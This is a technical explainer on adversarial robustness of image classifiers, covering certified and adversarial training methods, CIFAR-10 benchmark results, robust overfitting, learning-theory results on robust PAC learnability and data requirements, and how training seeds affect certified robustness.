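A low adversarial loss doesn't guarantee that a network is robust, because the attack may be weak. Any change to the weights that makes the attack fail lowers the loss, even if the network is no more robust against other attacks. This happens in practice when developers save time by training with an attack that takes a single large step. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy under multi-step attacks can suddenly drop to about 0% during such training, while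 the network still resists the single-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and a developer who monitored only the single-step attack would miss it. Adding random noise before the step helps at moderate ε, but larger values need an extra penalty in the loss.

The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every picture the same label when trained against the multi-step attack. They suggest that separating whole boxes of pictures requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the original pictures.

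Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers have certified high robustness for some small adversarially trained networks. For larger ones, robustness is usually too hard to prove.

### Training on a bound

Certified training runs a verifier during training. For each picture, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over every rival class, and the loss function uses these bounds instead of the actual margins. With interval bounds, the small network's loss is 0.771, and the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the loss on a two-class training picture falls below 0.693, the bound on the margin is positive, which certifies the network on that picture.

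We can see what this does to a network by varying the weight on h₁ in the small network, so that the margin is h₂ − vh₁ − 0.05. So far, v has been 1.

| Weight v | Margin on the original picture | True lowest margin at ε = 0.1 | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Interval bounds treat h₁ and h₂ as independent. Halving v halves the resulting error in the bound, which is now tight enough to certify the picture. Setting v to zero makes the bound exact, but h₁ may be needed for other pictures. Suppose the picture (0.6, 0.1) belongs to the other class, so its margin should be negative. The margin is −0.35 when v is 1, but it rises to 0.15 when v is 0, and the network misclassifies the picture. Certified training pushes a network towards weights that make the bounds tighter, and those weights may fit ordinary pictures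 less well.

At the start of training, interval bounds for a large network are too loose to be useful at the full ε. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and raised it gradually over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). For the small network, the interval bound is 0.25 − 4ε, so at ε = 0.02 it is 0.17 and training differs little from ordinary training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes a second gradual change in the same method. The loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the verified loss, and κ falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows. Later researchers shortened the gradual increase in ε by choosing better starting weights and adding a penalty that keeps the bounds stable.

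### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Training only on interval bounds greatly reduces accuracy. Two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, drop the strict upper bound during training and rely on a stronger verifier afterwards.

SABR first attacks the picture, then computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around the point the attack finds. The smaller box has half-width τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and lies inside the original neighbourhood. In the small network with τ = 0.4, this box could cover x₁ from 0.56 to 0.64 and x₂ from 0.30 to 0.38. The interval bound on the margin is then −0.03 instead of −0.15, and the loss is 0.708 instead of 0.771.

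MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

L = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

With α = 0.5, the small network's loss is 0.5 × 0.771 + 0.5 × 0.668, or about 0.720. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives training on interval bounds alone.

Both results are above the true worst loss of 0.668, but neither method guarantees this. SABR leaves out most of the neighbourhood, and with a small α the average may be too low if the attack missed the worst picture. A low loss from either method therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust around a picture, even one it was trained on.

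The best settings depend heavily on the radius ε. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reimplemented the main methods in one program and tuned them all. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best α for MTL-IBP was 0.01, and the best τ for SABR was 0.1. At 8/255, they were 0.5 and 0.7. The best training at the smaller radius was therefore mostly adversarial, with a little emphasis on tighter bounds.

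This pull was slight, but it was enough to make a proof possible. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, interval bounds certified 0.62% of test pictures, linear bounds 23.31%, and branch and bound 64.41%. Mao and colleagues estimate that only 1.5% to 3.4% of this network's ReLUs were unstable in a typical neighbourhood, so the verifier had few to split.

### Why the loosest bounds often train best

Training with linear bounds usually gives worse results than training with interval bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter on a given network. Mao and colleagues report that interval bounds remain the most effective approximation for training, and all the leading methods in their comparison use them in some form.

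The leading explanation is how the bound responds to changes in the weights. Training follows the gradient, so it needs a loss that changes smoothly and predictably. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, but some linear methods choose the line below an unstable ReLU by a rule, for example slope 1 if the upper limit is further from zero than the lower limit, and slope 0 otherwise. A tiny change to a weight can then switch the line and make the bound jump. Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that blame such jumps, along with sharp bends in the loss and its high sensitivity to the weights.

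Loose bounds at the start of training are also less of a problem because training changes the network in ways that tighten them. In the small network, the gap between the interval bound and the true lowest margin shrank from 0.20 to zero as v fell to zero. The same thing happens on a larger scale. For the CIFAR-10 network trained only with interval bounds at 2/255, those bounds certified 54.22% of pictures, and the full verifier added less than two percentage points.

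This second explanation has a limit. Mao and colleagues found that, at small ε, networks with tighter interval bounds consistently had lower certified accuracy, so forcing the bounds to be tight is harmful when a strong verifier is available. The pattern was less clear at large ε. The rule that loose bounds train best also has exceptions. CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the last part of the calculation, certified more pictures than pure interval training at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

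### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues used the same seven-layer design throughout. With ordinary training it classified 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

| Training | ε | Correct on ordinary pictures | Certified accuracy | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| Interval bounds | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
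| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| Interval bounds | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

At 2/255, the newer methods clearly beat pure interval training, by about eight percentage points in certified accuracy and ten or more in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, they certify hardly any more pictures. Over three seeds, interval training averaged 34.99% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The gain of nearly six points in ordinary accuracy is more convincing.

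Each row shows one setting of a trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues searched more settings, they found better combinations of the two for most methods. SABR generally did best when ordinary accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy was.

At 8/255, certified training scored slightly higher under attack than the standard form of adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues also found that, on some shallow networks with a large ε, training on interval bounds gave better accuracy under attack than adversarial training with ten steps. But a more elaborate adversarial method in Mao and colleagues' comparison reached 42.48%, ahead of every certified method.

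The certified methods also tend to fail on the same pictures. Mao and colleagues compared six networks, each trained with a different method for 8/255. If their failures were independent, about 766 of the 10,000 test pictures would have no certificate from any of the six. The actual number was 5,206. Some pictures seem to be hard for all these methods, so a developer would gain little by running several networks together.

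Proofs at this scale are feasible but slow. For perturbations of up to 2/255, training the MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours on one graphics card, and certifying the test set took about three days.

### The best results under attack

Developers who do without certificates can use much larger networks and far more data. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy, 95.76% on ordinary pictures and 74.97% under AutoAttack, but this result is not on the RobustBench list.

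Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the strongest network is out of date. That network, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and this operation interferes with the gradients that attacks follow. An attack designed to get around the operation lowered the score to 73.10%, below the original network's score. Wu and colleagues' score of 74.97% could fall in the same way, although their network is a standard design with no such operation.

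The basic method has not changed since 2017. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten attack steps of size 2/255 and a loss called TRADES, which is common to current recipes. TRADES is the loss on the original picture plus a penalty for how much the network's output changes when the picture is attacked. A larger penalty usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on original pictures.

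Most of the recent progress comes from adding generated training data. Researchers train a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on the CIFAR-10 training pictures and have it produce millions of new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. Wu and colleagues measured the effect with a smaller network. Trained only on the original pictures, it scored 77.16% on ordinary test pictures and 56.85% under a 40-step attack. When nine-tenths of its training pictures were generated, the scores rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Larger networks and longer training added a few more points.

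These scores are about twice the certified accuracies at 8/255 in the table above. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in robustness, because the larger networks resist attacks that defeat the smaller ones, but no verifier can yet measure how large that part is.

### Robustness can decline during training

Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust. Accuracy on attacked test pictures often rises to a peak and then falls, while the loss on the training pictures keeps decreasing. Huang and colleagues call this robust overfitting and note that accuracy on ordinary test pictures stays stable, so the usual check of that accuracy would not reveal the decline. The network is learning to resist attacks on its training pictures, but this resistance carries over less and less to new ones.

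Accuracy under attack tends to peak just after the first reduction in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. Trainers usually reduce this rate at fixed points during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows accuracy under attack jumping just after the first reduction, at epoch 100, and dropping in the epochs that follow.

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists one weak attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones, even on its training pictures. Training with a stronger attack prevents catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

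One remedy is to stop training early. In an earlier method that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers set aside 1,024 training pictures, attack them after every epoch, and keep the version of the network that does best. Another remedy is to train on generated pictures, which Huang and colleagues consider arguably the most effective so far. Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million generated pictures for up to 10,000 epochs and simply kept the final network.

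The stopping rule is therefore part of the learning algorithm. Two developers who run the same code on the same data but stop training at different points may get networks with the same ordinary accuracy and quite different robustness.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust training rarely report how well the same network does with ordinary training, so Bunzel collected those figures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust networks were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For the 41 robust networks that could be compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average gap was 7.92 points. The gap was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and 8.52 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

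These averages may understate how much robust training lowers accuracy, because many of the robust networks trained on millions of generated pictures and the ordinary ones generally did not. They may also overstate it, because they include many older networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65% accuracy, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary network of any design. For Wu and colleagues' network, the gap is 3.74 points.

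Training for certified robustness lowers ordinary accuracy more. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP lost 12 points of ordinary accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 misclassifies 46% of ordinary pictures, compared with 9% after ordinary training. The loss can be small on an easy task. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the same method kept 99.18% ordinary accuracy, compared with 99.50% after ordinary training, and certified 98.37% of the digits. Road signs have simple, standard designs, which may make them easier to classify than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but neither set of results shows how much accuracy a sign reader would lose.

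Robust training can also make networks less accurate on pictures altered in everyday ways. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on such pictures and found that adversarial and certified training both helped with blur, noise and pixelation. But both left networks worse than ordinary ones at handling changes in brightness and contrast, such as those that occur when a car drives into a tunnel.

Gilmer and colleagues' break-even formula gives the share of pictures that must be under attack before a robust network is more accurate overall than an ordinary one. If the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, as RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network does at 8/255, switching to Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network would raise overall accuracy only if more than 26% of pictures were under attack. For the MTL-IBP network, the share would have to exceed 50%. The formula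 doesn't include any benefit from having a proof, so a developer who chooses certified training at this ε has to value the proof for its own sake.

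## What it means to call a learning algorithm robust

Each accuracy in the previous section is that of a particular network. Such a network shows what a training method can produce, but running the method again will give different weights, so a claim about the method needs its own definition.

### A definition that covers every run

A learning algorithm A takes a training sample S and random choices r, and returns a network A(S, r). The sample is a set of labelled pictures, each drawn independently from the same distribution as the pictures the network will process in use. The random choices include the starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the starting points of the attacks. The algorithm also includes the stopping rule and any step in which the developer trains several networks and keeps one.

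For a given ε, a learning algorithm is robust at level q if

P( robust accuracy of A(S, r) ≥ q ) ≥ 1 − β

The probability is over both S and r, and β is the failure probability. If q = 60%, β = 5%, and many developers each collected their own sample and trained one network, at least 95% of those networks would have a robust accuracy of 60% or more.

An average over runs is less informative because it doesn't show how much the runs vary. A method that averages 60% might reach 60% every time, or 90% in two-thirds of runs and 0% in the rest.

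Suppose a fragile method reaches the required level in only 5% of runs. A developer who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one network that reaches the level. Any certificates for that network are valid, but the next run still has only a 5% chance of success. If a reliable method succeeds in 95% of runs, 20 runs have the same 64% chance of producing at least one weak network, so one weak network among 20 does not refute a claim with β = 5%.

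A developer who can measure robust accuracy well can make a fragile method reliable by training 59 networks with it and keeping the best, which succeeds about 95% of the time. The algorithm is then the whole procedure, including the selection. This works only if the failures come from r, as they did for Le and Cao's ten networks, which differed only in the seed. All 59 runs share the same sample, so if it contains hardly any signs at night, a new seed will not help.

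### Robust risk and robust learnability

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied when such algorithms exist. They measure a classifier h by its robust risk:

R(h) = P( h(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ in the perturbation set of X )

If the perturbation set is the ε-neighbourhood, robust risk is one minus robust accuracy. The main results are for classifiers with two labels.

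The theory starts with a class H of classifiers, such as all the networks that one design can represent with different weights. H is robustly PAC learnable if some learning algorithm meets the following condition for every η and β above zero, given a large enough sample:

P( R(A(S)) ≤ (lowest robust risk in H) + η ) ≥ 1 − β

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct." β limits how often the algorithm fails, and η limits its excess risk when it succeeds. One sample size has to be enough for every possible distribution of pictures and labels.

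This condition compares the algorithm with the best classifier in H, so it does not guarantee any particular level q. If the best network of some design has a robust accuracy of 45%, an algorithm that reliably reaches 44% does well by this standard. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme example of an attacker who can turn any picture into any other. Any classifier that gives different answers for different pictures is then wrong somewhere in every perturbation set, so only constant classifiers are worth considering. If one of them has zero robust risk, all the pictures have the same label and a single example reveals it. The class of all classifiers is therefore robustly learnable against this attacker, but a constant classifier is useless for reading signs.

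### VC dimension, proper rules and improper rules

Whether a class of classifiers is learnable in the ordinary sense, without an attacker, depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number k for which classifiers in the class can give some set of k pictures all 2ᵏ combinations of two labels. Suppose each classifier labels a picture "day" if its average brightness is above some threshold, and "night" otherwise. One picture can receive either label, but with two pictures, no threshold labels the darker one "day" and the brighter one "night", so the VC dimension is 1. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, it is 3.

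A class of classifiers is learnable in the ordinary sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A learner can then simply choose a classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training sample. Learning theorists call this rule proper because it always returns a member of the class. An improper rule may return a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote among several members.

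The robust version of this rule chooses a classifier with the lowest robust risk on the training sample. Adversarial training is an approximation of it. Montasser and colleagues proved two theorems about such learning:

- For some class of VC dimension 1 and some perturbation sets, no proper rule learns robustly, however large the sample.
- For every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, some improper rule learns robustly.

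### Three stop signs and three flawed classifiers

A small example with three pictures of stop signs shows how proper rules fail. The pictures, A, B and C, have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. The class contains three classifiers, h_A, h_B and h_C. Each answers "stop" everywhere except at one altered picture, which is near A for h_A, near B for h_B and near C for h_C. All three label the original pictures correctly.

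Suppose the car will meet only two of the pictures, equally often, and the training sample is a single picture, A. A proper rule should avoid h_A but has to guess between h_B and h_C. If the car will meet A and B, the robust risk is 50% for h_B and 0% for h_C. If it will meet A and C, the reverse is true. The sample fits both cases equally well, so if they are equally likely, the expected robust risk is 25%.

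The general construction uses 3m pictures with disjoint neighbourhoods. For each way of choosing m of them, the class has a classifier with one flaw near each chosen picture, and no two classifiers share a flaw. The car will meet 2m of the pictures, and the learner sees m examples. Some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on the 2m pictures. But for any proper rule, there is at least one choice of those 2m pictures for which the rule has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

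For any fixed m, more examples would solve the problem. Montasser and colleagues therefore put groups of pictures for every m into one class, and made the classifiers for each group fail on all the other groups. As a result, every sample size is too small for some group.

The VC dimension nevertheless stays at 1, because for any two flaws within one group, at least one of the four combinations of labels for the altered pictures is missing. If the flaws belong to the same classifier, every classifier in the group gives the two pictures the same label. If they belong to different classifiers, no classifier in the group mislabels both. But a low VC dimension limits only how complicated the labels can be. The pictures at which a classifier is robust can still form a huge variety of patterns, so robustness on the training pictures is a poor guide to robustness on new ones.

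A majority vote of h_A, h_B and h_C solves the problem. At most one of them is wrong on any altered picture, so the majority always answers "stop". The vote has zero robust risk, but it is not one of the three classifiers, so no proper rule could return it.

### Why voting works for every class of finite VC dimension

The improper rule of 2019 also takes a majority vote, but its guarantee needs a very large sample. The required number of examples grows with V × V\*, where V is the VC dimension and V\* is the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2ⱽ⁺¹ − 1. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the number could instead grow in proportion to V.

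Two papers from 2026 answered yes. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains classifiers robustly on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use random subsets that include each training example with probability one half. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the required sample size is of the order of

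(V + log(1/β)) / η

Without that assumption, η² replaces η. Up to constant factors, ordinary learning needs the same number of examples in the worst case.

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the result for zero robust risk by counting errors on left-out examples. Suppose they leave one example out, train a classifier on every subset of the rest, and the majority vote misclassifies some altered version of the missing example. Then at least half of these classifiers misclassify that version, and their training subsets make up at least a quarter of all subsets of the full sample. A classifier trained on a subset that includes the example never misclassifies that version, because robust training has made it correct on the example's whole perturbation set.

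Suppose this happens for q of the examples. Then at least 1/16 of the subsets must each produce q/5 or more of these errors. Because the VC dimension is finite, the errors can form only a limited number of patterns, so many subsets must produce the same pattern of at least q/5 errors. Those subsets must all omit the same q/5 examples, but at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do. When q is large, this fraction is too small to include that many subsets. Therefore q is at most 60V, whatever the sample size.

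With n training examples, the expected robust risk of the vote is therefore less than 60V/n. For a class of VC dimension 1, 6,000 examples bring it below 1%.

Voting over all subsets would take 2ⁿ training runs. A random selection of about V\* runs is enough, but Montasser proved that for some classes fewer than V\* runs can fail, however much data there is. When V = 10, V\* can be 2,047, whereas without an attacker a vote among three runs is enough for optimal learning. V\* is much smaller for many natural classes, and for linear classifiers it equals V.

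### What the theorems imply for neural networks

Montasser and colleagues built the flaws into their classifiers by hand, and they left open whether any neural network design of practical interest behaves this way. Their theorem shows that a finite VC dimension and a low robust risk on the training pictures do not guarantee success, but it does not show that adversarial training of a single network must fail on road signs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that resisted attacks on essentially all its training pictures but on only 47% of test pictures.

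Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, proved that the failure of proper rules persists even when the perturbation sets are ordinary Euclidean balls. It also persists under an easier standard, which compares the learner with the best classifier for a slightly larger ball. Their solution to this easier problem is to train one classifier robustly for the larger ball, then label each input by a majority vote over that classifier's answers at nearby points. This method resembles randomized smoothing. It removes isolated flaws like those near the three stop signs, because the points around a single wrong point outvote it.

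Whether a rule is proper also depends on how broad the class is. A developer can combine three networks and their vote into one larger network, so a rule that is improper for the small design may be proper for a larger one. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting and making a network larger may be related ways to improve robustness on new pictures, but have not proved them equivalent.

They also ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks could reduce robust overfitting. Voting helps only if the networks fail on different altered pictures. Mao and colleagues' six networks mostly lacked certificates for the same pictures, which gives some reason to doubt that voting would help.

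The guarantees are also too weak to give a useful q or β for a real network. The VC dimension of common network designs is at least on the order of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a bound like 60V/n is far above 1 and so doesn't rule out any error rate. The proofs also assume that robust training finds a classifier with the lowest possible robust risk on the sample, but adversarial training relies on attacks that can miss errors.

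*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) shows that some classes are robustly learnable in the mathematical sense, but no computer program can learn them robustly, even though a program can learn them in the ordinary sense.

### Which classes are robustly learnable

A finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning but not necessary, as the example of the all-powerful attacker shows. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) found a quantity that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable for given perturbation sets. It comes from a graph whose points are whole data sets. Two data sets are linked if they differ in one example, the two differing examples have different labels, and an attacker could turn them into the same picture. Montasser has since shown that this quantity is at most a constant multiple of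 the VC dimension. It can be much smaller, but its definition is hard to apply to a real network.

The 2022 paper also identifies a limit of adversarial training, which uses only altered versions of the training pictures. This limit matters when there are many pairs of "stop" and "yield" pictures, each with an altered picture between them that the attacker can produce from only one of the two. The correct label for the altered picture is that of the picture it can be produced from. A method given the perturbation sets of only its training pictures has to guess this label for every new pair, while a method given the sets for all pictures needs no training examples in this case. For the ε-neighbourhood, the perturbation set of every picture is known in advance, but ordinary adversarial training does not use it after training. Randomized smoothing, for example, does use such information when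 it classifies a new picture.

### How much more data robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more data, even on a very simple problem. Each input has d values and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The input is y·θ plus random noise, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1. The noise in each value has typical size σ, roughly a small constant times d^(1/4), so no single value is strong evidence of the class.

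A learner needs only one example to reach ordinary accuracy if it uses that example, multiplied by its label, as the weights w of a linear classifier. On a new input, the signal across all d values adds up to about d while the noise largely cancels, so the error rate is at most 1%.

An attacker can lower the margin by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). After one example, each weight is mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so the attacker can remove about ε × d × d^(1/4) from the margin. This reduction exceeds the signal, d, once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. To keep the attacker's effect below the signal, √n must be larger than about ε × d^(1/4), so n must be larger than about ε²√d.

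This calculation is for one method, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust risk is close to 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs at least about √d / log d examples, while the number needed for ordinary learning does not grow with d. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so √d is seven times as large.

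How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1, much as the pixels of MNIST are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a linear classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs no more than ordinary learning does, because rounding removes any change too small to flip a value.

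These results are compatible with the 2026 finding that robustness requires no additional data, because the 2026 bounds are for the worst possible distribution. Linear classifiers with d inputs have a VC dimension of about d, so on the worst distribution even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to d. Schmidt and colleagues studied a problem that is unusually easy for ordinary learning, and its robust version needs more data but still less than that worst case. A developer with one particular collection of road pictures may therefore need much more data for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

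Much of the additional data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust risk into ordinary errors and cases where an attack changes the network's answer. Measuring the second part requires no labels, only a comparison of the network's answers with and without the attack. Car makers can collect road footage much more cheaply than they can label it.

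Weakening the robustness requirement can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes a proof that, for some classes, robustness to all but a small share of alterations needs no more examples than ordinary learning. But harmful alterations are usually a tiny share of the total, so a network can meet this weaker requirement and still be vulnerable to the ones an attacker looks for.

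### When an altered input has its own correct label

Robust risk compares the classifier's output on an altered input with the label of the original. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) instead compares it with the correct label of the altered input. If h is the classifier, c the true rule, x the original input and x′ the altered one, an error means h(x′) ≠ c(x′) rather than h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier then has to match the true rule even on altered inputs that never occur in the data.

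Suppose every stop sign in the training pictures is red and octagonal, and every other sign is neither. The true rule might be "red means stop" or "octagonal means stop". Both fit the data perfectly, so no number of these examples can distinguish them. If an attacker changes only the colour or only the shape of a sign, the two rules give different answers, and any classifier is wrong under one of them. The classifier's risk is therefore at least 50% under at least one of the rules.

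Gourdeau and colleagues generalised this argument. If the learner must cope with every distribution and the attacker can flip a single bit of the input, the only learnable classes are trivial ones, with at most two classifiers that disagree everywhere. Here, a class is learnable if the number of examples needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of bits, 1/η and 1/β.

When the input distribution is known, the difficulty of robust learning depends on how many bits the attacker can flip. Suppose the inputs are random bits and the learner must find a rule such as "answer 1 if bits 2, 5 and 9 are all on". The attacker can flip ρ bits, and two candidate rules use separate sets of 2ρ bits. With ρ = 10, a random input satisfies a given rule about once in a million times, so a few thousand examples will almost certainly all have the answer 0, whichever rule is correct. But about half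 of a rule's 20 bits are already on, and the attacker can often switch on the rest. The altered input then usually satisfies one rule but not the other. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows exponentially with ρ, whereas ordinary learning needs a number proportional to the number of bits.

These negative results matter little for road signs when ε is small. If the correct label is the same throughout every neighbourhood, c(x′) always equals c(x) and both definitions of error agree. Two possible rules that disagree on an altered picture then also disagree on the original, so ordinary examples can distinguish them. The results become relevant when ε is large enough to change what a sign shows. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer their definition for such cases because under the usual one even the true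 rule can have a positive robust risk.

### Xu and Mannor's "algorithmic robustness"

The term "robust learning algorithm" also has a definition that does not involve an attacker. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) call an algorithm robust if the space of labelled examples can be divided into K regions, fixed before training, so that whenever a new example falls in the same region as a training example, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most τ.

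If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − β the average losses on training data and new data differ by at most

τ + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/β)) / n )

With K = 1,000 regions, 50,000 examples, M = 1 and β = 5%, the second term is about 0.17. The formula is less useful for pictures because K can be enormous. Dividing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture into 16 ranges makes K a number with 3,700 digits.

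The guarantee concerns ordinary loss on unaltered new examples, so, as Montasser and colleagues point out, it provides no information about robust learnability. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns a classifier that labels every input "stop" satisfies Xu and Mannor's definition with τ = 0 and at most two regions per class, because the classifier's loss depends only on the correct label. Conversely, *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model can do well on new data even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust in this sense.

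### Who needs which claim

A certificate for a single network is valid whether the network came from a reliable method or was the best of a hundred attempts, so an inspector approving that network doesn't need to know which. But if the developer chose the network for its certified accuracy on some test pictures, the inspector should measure that accuracy again on new pictures, because the original score is probably too high.

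A network's certificate stops applying when its weights change, even if the manufacturer only rounds them to fit a smaller chip. A manufacturer that retrains for every software update therefore relies on its training method. With monthly updates and β = 5%, it has a 46% chance of producing at least one weak network in a year if failures are independent. To guarantee that this chance stays below 5% even if failures are not independent, β must be no more than about 0.4% per update.

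If the manufacturer tests every network before release and rejects the weak ones, an unreliable training method mainly adds cost and delay. If it releases updates without testing them, drivers bear the risk of a failed training run. A company that sells training software never sees the networks its customers will train, so it can make claims only about the method.

Any claim about a learning algorithm also depends on where the training pictures come from. A β estimated on German roads may not apply once the manufacturer adds pictures from Japan, where stop signs are triangular. A certificate for an existing network is still valid, but the network's test pictures may no longer represent what the car will encounter.

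## Testing a claim about a learning algorithm

A claim that a learning algorithm is robust is a prediction that at least a share 1 − β of the networks it trains in the future will reach robust accuracy q. Testing this prediction requires several training runs and test pictures that had no influence on the training or the choice of settings. Papers on certified training often lack at least one of these.

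### Ten networks that differ only in the seed

Le and Cao, whose ten MNIST networks differed so widely in certified robustness, used small four-layer residual networks. They trained them without attacked pictures or bounds and stopped each run once the network reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test pictures per network. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. They shrank these pictures to 28 × 28 grey pixels and stopped training at 84% accuracy.

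To find out whether a seed that gives good results on some pictures also does so on others, the researchers also split the 100 pictures into two halves and correlated the networks' scores on one half with their scores on the other.

| Pictures | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation over ten seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
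| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

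Ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars frost. These figures are small partly because every run stopped at the same accuracy, but accuracy usually varies little between seeds anyway. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and fewer on ImageNet. Le and Cao cite a standard deviation of 0.1 points from the ImageNet runs.

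The MNIST spread is so large partly because the certified share falls steeply as ε grows. Between 0.006 and 0.008 the mean dropped by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A network that withstands changes 0.001 larger than average, a quarter of one brightness step, would therefore score roughly 30 points higher. Networks trained from different seeds may differ only slightly in the size of change they tolerate, but that difference determines whether a network passes a safety requirement set at ε = 0.007.

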